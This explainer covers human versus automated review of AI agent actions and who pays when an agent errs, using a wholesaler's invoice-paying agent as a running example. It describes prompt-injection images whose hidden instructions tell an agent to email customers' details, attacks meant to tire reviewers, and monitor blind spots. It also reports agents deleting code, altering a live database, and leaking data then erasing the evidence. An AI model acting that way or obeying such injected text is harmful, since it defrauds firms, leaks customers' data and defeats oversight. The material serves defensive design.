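Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company moved away from approval prompts. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic concluded that people had stopped paying close attention. Some turned the prompts off, which left no check. The company's incident log included cases in which one agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another tried to alter a live database.

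By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The planted command is better evidence of it. Anthropic's automated check, Auto Mode, blocked 89% of the same planted commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. It also performed no worse in long sessions.

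Anthropic sells this product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. But the gap of 89% to 13.6% is too large for that alone to explain. OpenAI has made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that cross a set boundary.

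The first argument against relying on automated checks is that they miss some unwanted actions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, the automated check let 17% through. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three coding products missed 67% to 92% of actions outside the user's authorization. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorized, the checkers missed 8% to 26% and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The wholesaler could write such a statement in one line: "Pay invoices that match an open order, to the account on file, up to $5,000."

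Anthropic designed Auto Mode's action check not to receive the material the agent has read, so an attacker can't use that material to manipulate the check directly. Anthropic accepts that the check therefore can't determine whether a detail came from a real record or the agent made it up. For example, it can assess whether paying a supplier is part of the agent's job, but not whether an account number taken from a scan is right. If the check did read the scan, the same forgery could mislead both it and the agent.

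An automated check can therefore reasonably replace a tired person clicking through routine requests, but it is a poor substitute for phoning the supplier. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Sending every action to a person could also make matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 decisions and then tires. When this reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the rate of tiring, so the simulation can't be used to determine the limit for real people. It shows how an attacker could hide one bad request behind many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also expects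 attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

OpenAI's advice for its automated reviewer applies to people too: if too many ordinary actions need review, fix the agent's boundaries first.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when:

p × L × d > c

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if it goes ahead.
- d is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.
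- c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a review costs $4 (six minutes at $40 an hour) and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions. For a $1,200 loss, review saves money on average when the chance of harm, p, is above 4 / (1,200 × 0.5), or 0.67%. For a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 0.016%. The table below shows the break-even chance of harm for a $4 review. The inputs are invented, except for the 13.6% in the last column, which comes from Anthropic's test.

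| Loss | Reviewer catches 90% | Catches 50% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 7.4% | 13% | 49% |
| $1,200 | 0.37% | 0.67% | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.009% | 0.016% | 0.059% |

Halving the cost of a review halves every figure. The cost should include the cost of wrongly stopping legitimate actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw the fullest display rejected 14% of legitimate requests. If each mistake cost the wholesaler $10 in follow-up work, a review would cost about $5.40, and the 0.67% figure would rise to 0.9%.

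Reviewing every damage photo would cost the wholesaler more than it saves. The wholesaler assumed that 1% of the photos are fake, but 13% would have to be fake for review to pay for itself. People may also be no better than chance at spotting the fakes.

Whether to review invoices without a purchase order is harder to decide. The account comparison catches a wrong account but not a wrong amount, and the model misreads the amount on an assumed 0.5% of invoices. If each of those errors also costs $1,200, review saves more than it costs once more than about 0.17% of these invoices are forged, or roughly 4 of the 2,400 received each year. The reviewer can also ask the employee who is supposed to have ordered the goods, which is a much better check than glancing at the scan.

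Under the original design, the wholesaler expected about 0.3 successful attacks a year from instructions hidden in its 31,200 images, a chance of 0.001% per image. Reviewing every image would cost $124,800 a year and prevent at most half of a $15,600 expected loss. Removing the agent's ability to write its own emails was much cheaper. If 1 in 100 images were hostile and 10% of those succeeded, the chance would be 0.1% per image, and review would save more than it cost even with the least attentive reviewer in the table.

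A change to a supplier's bank account is the clearest case for requiring a person's approval. If a phone call to verify the request costs $15 and catches 90% of frauds, and a false account would divert $50,000 before anyone noticed, the call saves more than it costs on average when more than 1 request in 3,000 is fraudulent.

The formula works with averages. A firm that one large loss would bankrupt should require approval well below the break-even point.

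### Checking a sample

If a firm checks a random share s of its agent's actions afterwards, and k of the actions were bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A checker who reviews 5% of actions has a 5% chance of catching a single bad one, a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20, and a 90% chance of catching at least one of 45. These figures assume that the checker recognises every bad action they review. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls to 40%.

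A 5% sample would give the wholesaler 130 checks a month, at a cost of $520. It would probably reveal a recurring fault, such as the model misreading every invoice from a new supplier, but only after many wrong payments. Checking the first few invoices from each new supplier would reveal that fault sooner. The sample would be nearly useless against a single $50,000 leak.

Because the sample is small, each check can be more thorough. The firm wouldn't pay to have 600 cracked plates shipped back each month, but it could ask customers to return a few of the 30 in the sample. Separate software should choose the sample at random, so that neither the agent nor a customer can predict which claims someone will check.

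### What to show the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. Hossain and colleagues' most successful display provided some of this information. It quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action, stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, and linked that statement to the recorded events behind it. The median decision took 33 seconds with this display and 16 seconds with a short description.

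Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from the layout. A plain log of the same facts in time order cut approvals of harmful requests from 55% to 32.5%. The better layout cut them to 24%, but the difference between the log and the better layout could be due to chance.

For an invoice, the screen should show the picture as the model received it beside the order, the delivery record and the supplier file, with any differences marked. In the loan study described earlier, mismatched numbers were the only real signs of forgery that reviewers found. Software with access to the firm's records should generate the description of the consequence, for example "This pays $1,200 to an account we have never used". The agent's summary shouldn't be the main evidence, because whatever misled the agent will probably have affected the summary too.

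The firm can measure d by occasionally putting a known bad invoice in the queue, with payment disabled. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that telling reviewers when they miss one might also keep them alert for a while.

### Records the agent cannot change

Many firms put approval rules in the agent's written instructions, where nothing enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote for a coding agent. By its automated count, only 6.9% of the rules about authorization and approval had a matching built-in control, and that figure is probably too high. The payment software should refuse to act until it has an approval from a system that the agent can't write to. Otherwise, an agent under an attacker's influence could falsely report that a manager had agreed.

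Each approval should cover one payee, account and amount, and lapse if any of them changes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the whole session. Session-wide approval is convenient for programmers, but if a person approved payments this way for a genuine invoice, the agent could then pay a forged one without further approval.

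Separate software should also keep the log. One attack that Li and colleagues tested made an email agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. The model's written reasoning is useful to keep, but it can't replace a record of the model's actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

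For each action, the log should contain:

- the image exactly as the model received it, along with the original file
- the instructions and history in the model's input, and the model's version and settings
- the model's full output and the command that the parser made from it
- the result of each automated check
- who approved the action, when, and what the screen showed them
- what the software then did, including the payment reference or message sent, and the old value of any record it changed

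The log must include the model's copy of the image because the original may not show the hostile words. It must also include every action, not just the job's outcome, because some agents finish the legitimate task after a harmful one. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the event record from their monitoring software, the share of multistep violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%.

Suppose a supplier calls on June 20 about a payment that was due on June 10. The log shows that the money went to an account added to the supplier file on May 28, and shows which employee approved the change. A search for that account number finds three more payments. The firm cancels one that is still in the queue and asks the bank to recall the two already sent, which may not work. The firm then restores the supplier's old account number from the log and confirms it by phone before paying anything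 more.

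## Who is responsible for what an unreviewed agent does

Courts and regulators generally treat an AI agent as a tool of the firm that uses it. Nobody can sue the agent, so when it pays the wrong account or makes a false promise, the loss usually falls on the firm first. The firm can try to recover the money from the person who made the image, the bank, the software vendor or the model's developer.

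Suppose the wholesaler still runs its original agent, which reads images, makes payments and writes its own emails.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Main obstacle to recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 paid to a forger's account | The wholesaler, which probably still owes the real supplier | The forger is hard to find, and the bank followed a valid order |
| A refund promised outside the firm's rules | The wholesaler, if the promise binds it | An honest customer did nothing wrong |
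| Customers' details emailed to a stranger | The customers, then the wholesaler through compensation and fines | The vendor's contract probably limits what it owes |

### Whether an agent's message binds the firm

A firm usually can't escape a contract just because nobody read it before the agent agreed. In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version, published by its Legislature as *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can form one with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule for agents whose actions are legally attributable to the firm. The Future of Privacy Forum's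 *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind the people who use them.

The uniform act's official commentary, from 1999, gives the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The order counts as the firm's own, as it would if an employee had typed it. A program that reorders at a set level is much more predictable than a model reading a stranger's scan. A court could treat the two differently, though the act does not. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, but a firm whose machine makes the mistake has to rely on general contract law.

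UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024, deals with surprising actions directly. UNCITRAL is the UN's commission on trade law, and its model laws have no force until a country enacts them. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on whose action counts as whose. Otherwise, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional Article 8 stops the other side from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

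- The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

For example, the packaging supplier might add a line to its invoice that raises the price from $3.00 to $3.50 a carton and asks for confirmation by email. If the line is in ordinary type and the agent confirms, the wholesaler may owe an extra $200 on each order of 400 cartons. If the supplier hid the line in faint type, it plainly knew that no one at the wholesaler would expect to agree to the increase, so Article 8 would probably stop it from relying on the agent's email.

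Firms can also settle this in their contracts. The wholesaler could agree with its suppliers that only a signed purchase order changes a price. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard clauses for automated dealings between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not adopted the May draft.

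### A refund promised against the firm's rules

The wholesaler's agent misread a delivery date and told a customer that a claim made after 47 days met the 30-day limit. The best-known decision about a promise like this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

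Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

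The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms it never produced. A firm with clear terms and good test records might do better.

Moffatt also had to prove a loss caused by believing the chatbot, and did so because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at full fare. The wholesaler's customer already had a broken plate, so they may have lost nothing by believing the agent, unless they bought a replacement because they expected the $60. They might still have a claim under contract or consumer law. A customer who faked the photo could hardly show that they reasonably relied on the agent's answer.

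### A payment to a fraudster

If a forger changes the account number on a supplier's genuine $1,200 invoice for cartons and the agent pays it, the wholesaler normally still owes the supplier and may have to pay twice.

The supplier may have to share the loss if a criminal used its email account to commit the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had paid a hacker who wrote from the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer's lack of care had contributed more to the loss. People made that payment, but a court could ask the same question about a payment made by an agent. The wholesaler would then have to explain why its software paid a new account without checking it against the supplier file.

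The wholesaler is less likely to recover the loss from the bank. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs US business transfers, a firm generally bears the loss on a payment order it authorized. The bank that receives the money may rely on the account number even when the name doesn't match, unless it knows about the mismatch. The wholesaler's software sent the order with the wholesaler's credentials, so the bank would say the wholesaler authorized it. The wholesaler can argue that it never authorized this payee, but it gave the agent the power to choose payees.

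Schemes that reimburse fraud victims mostly protect consumers and very small businesses. Since October 2024, Britain's scheme has required banks to refund many people whom a fraudster tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. It covers businesses only if they have fewer than ten staff and turnover or assets of no more than €2 million. The wholesaler pays more than that in invoices each month. The scheme's definition of fraud also assumes that the criminal deceived a person, so even a small firm might have to argue over a payment if the criminal deceived only software.

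Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. A business that sends payments in batches can opt out. If an agent receives the warning and pays anyway, the firm will find it hard to blame the bank. The firm should therefore not opt out, and its payment software should hold any payment that triggers a warning.

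### Customers' details sent to a stranger

A customer could send a photo containing a hostile instruction that appears when the software shrinks the image. The instruction is to email the details of the other claims in the agent's session. If the program keeps a day's claims in one session, the email could contain the names and addresses of about 30 people.

If those people are in the EU and the firm sells to them there, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The wholesaler is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and it has several duties:

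- It must have security that suits the risk (Article 32).
- It must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk (Article 33).
- It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high (Article 34).
- It may owe them compensation, including for distress (Article 82).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and fewer notifications, so a firm should check which version is in force.

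In a December 2023 case about a criminal attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. A firm that let one agent read strangers' photos, hold other customers' details and write to any address would struggle to prove that. Test results and a log of exactly what the agent sent would help.

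The company that runs the model usually acts as a processor, handling the data on the firm's behalf. A processor is liable if it breaks its own duties or ignores the firm's instructions. If the model followed an instruction in a photo, it isn't clear that the processor did either.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Rejecting a job applicant based on a scanned CV is probably significant enough for the rule to apply, while refusing a $60 refund probably isn't. Adding an employee who merely passes on the result may not be enough to avoid the rule. In another December 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA,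 the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

### When the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets duties for those who make and use AI systems, but it doesn't establish who must compensate a victim. Its strictest duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Under Article 26, a deployer (a business that uses the system) must assign competent people to that oversight, follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

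These duties don't apply yet to most of the systems they cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July and, according to National Law Review, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rest of the timetable is mostly unchanged, including the act's general start date of August 2, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

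The high-risk list includes agents that read CVs and reject applicants, but not agents that pay invoices or refund broken plates, however much money they handle. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the July amendment is meant to exclude systems that serve only automation, convenience or efficiency. The act therefore places few duties on those who build or use the wholesaler's agent. Since August 2026, its builder has had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The wholesaler must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the European Union weakened in July.

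### Whether skipping review was careless

For most of the wholesaler's actions, then, no rule requires human review, and a claim may depend on whether the firm took reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. The formula resembles the earlier test for when a review is worth its cost, but L here is the harm to other people.

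The agent that misread a label told a customer that a dish was safe in an oven at 220 degrees. If 1 in 1,000 such answers leads to an injury costing $20,000, and a $4 review catches half of the wrong answers, the review would prevent $10 of expected harm per answer. Skipping it would look careless. A firm that took the temperature from its own product database would spend less and prevent more harm, so it would have a good reason not to review each answer. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but a written estimate made before the accident is better evidence of care than one made afterwards.

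### Claims against the vendor and the developer

A firm's claim against its software vendor depends first on their contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the wholesaler paid $2,000 a month, the cap would be $24,000, less than half of the $50,000 it assumed a leaked supplier list would cost. Model developers' technical guides leave confirming payments to the firm that builds the agent, which makes it harder to argue that the developer promised to prevent bad payments.

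The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test those models. A buyer can try to negotiate a higher liability cap for data leaks, advance notice of model changes, and access to the vendor's logs, but a small firm may have to accept the standard terms.

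A vendor can sometimes be directly liable to outsiders. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software had screened applications for employers. The ruling did not decide whether any discrimination took place. None of these cases involved a manipulated image, so they give only indirect guidance on who should pay when one causes a loss.

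The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes either of these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it in some cases.

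The directive covers few of the losses in this example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. The wholesaler's $1,200 is a purely financial loss to a business, and leaking customer data does not destroy or corrupt it. A customer hurt by a shattered oven dish would have a better claim, though the agent's maker might argue that the agent gave bad information and was not a defective product.

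The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. For now, national laws fill those gaps, and they differ by country.

### What insurers cover

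A firm's crime insurance may cover social engineering fraud, in which a criminal deceives an employee into sending money, but often only up to a low limit. If the policy requires a deceived employee, the insurer may refuse a claim when the criminal deceived only an AI agent. Before the wholesaler lets the agent pay anyone, it should get a written answer from the insurer on whether the policy covers that case.

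General liability insurance would normally pay for the injury from the oven dish, but a policy may now exclude claims involving generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced these exclusions in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them, so a firm has to check its policy at each renewal. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. Armilla, for example, launched a policy in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

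### What Congress may change

The Trump administration prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act in ways nobody intended (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays.

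The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bill targets developers of the most advanced models, and its sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

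Even if Congress passed the bill, the wholesaler might not benefit. Customers whose details the agent leaked would be third parties, but a firm that chose to use the model may not be. It is also unclear whether sending a payment to a forged account number counts as an unintended action, because the firm had asked the agent to make the payment.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Because that bill addresses hacking, it would matter much less to a firm whose agent overpaid an invoice than to one whose agent broke into another company's system. Hawley's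 support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

### The deployer or the developer

The case for holding the deployer liable is that it chose what the agent can do, decided to skip human review and keeps the money this saves. It can also prevent losses most cheaply. A wholesaler, for example, can limit its agent to paying accounts already on file, whichever model it uses, while the model's developer has no access to those records. If the developer paid for every loss, the wholesaler would have less reason to set that limit.

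The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it knows more about the model's weaknesses and is the only party that can retrain a closed model. One weakness can also affect thousands of firms at once. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill that would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would let victims recover the whole loss from any responsible company in the chain. The institute's other draft bill would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had not been careless, and would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. That bill wouldn't help the wholesaler, because a misdirected $1,200 payment is not catastrophic harm.

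Critics object that strict liability would hold back innovation. In a comment on an earlier California bill, the Institute for Law & AI replied that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This argument is strongest when the developer alone caused the harm. When an agent pays a forged invoice, the forger, the firm that skipped the account check and perhaps the model all contributed to the loss.

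For ordinary losses like the wholesaler's, the deployer is more to blame, because it could have prevented most of them with a simple check against its own records. Developers have a stronger duty to disclose problems that customers can't easily discover. For example, the older image attack described above worked far more often on a newer Claude model than on an earlier one. If the developer didn't tell a firm about such a change before it upgraded, the firm would have a reasonable complaint, though perhaps no legal claim under a standard contract.
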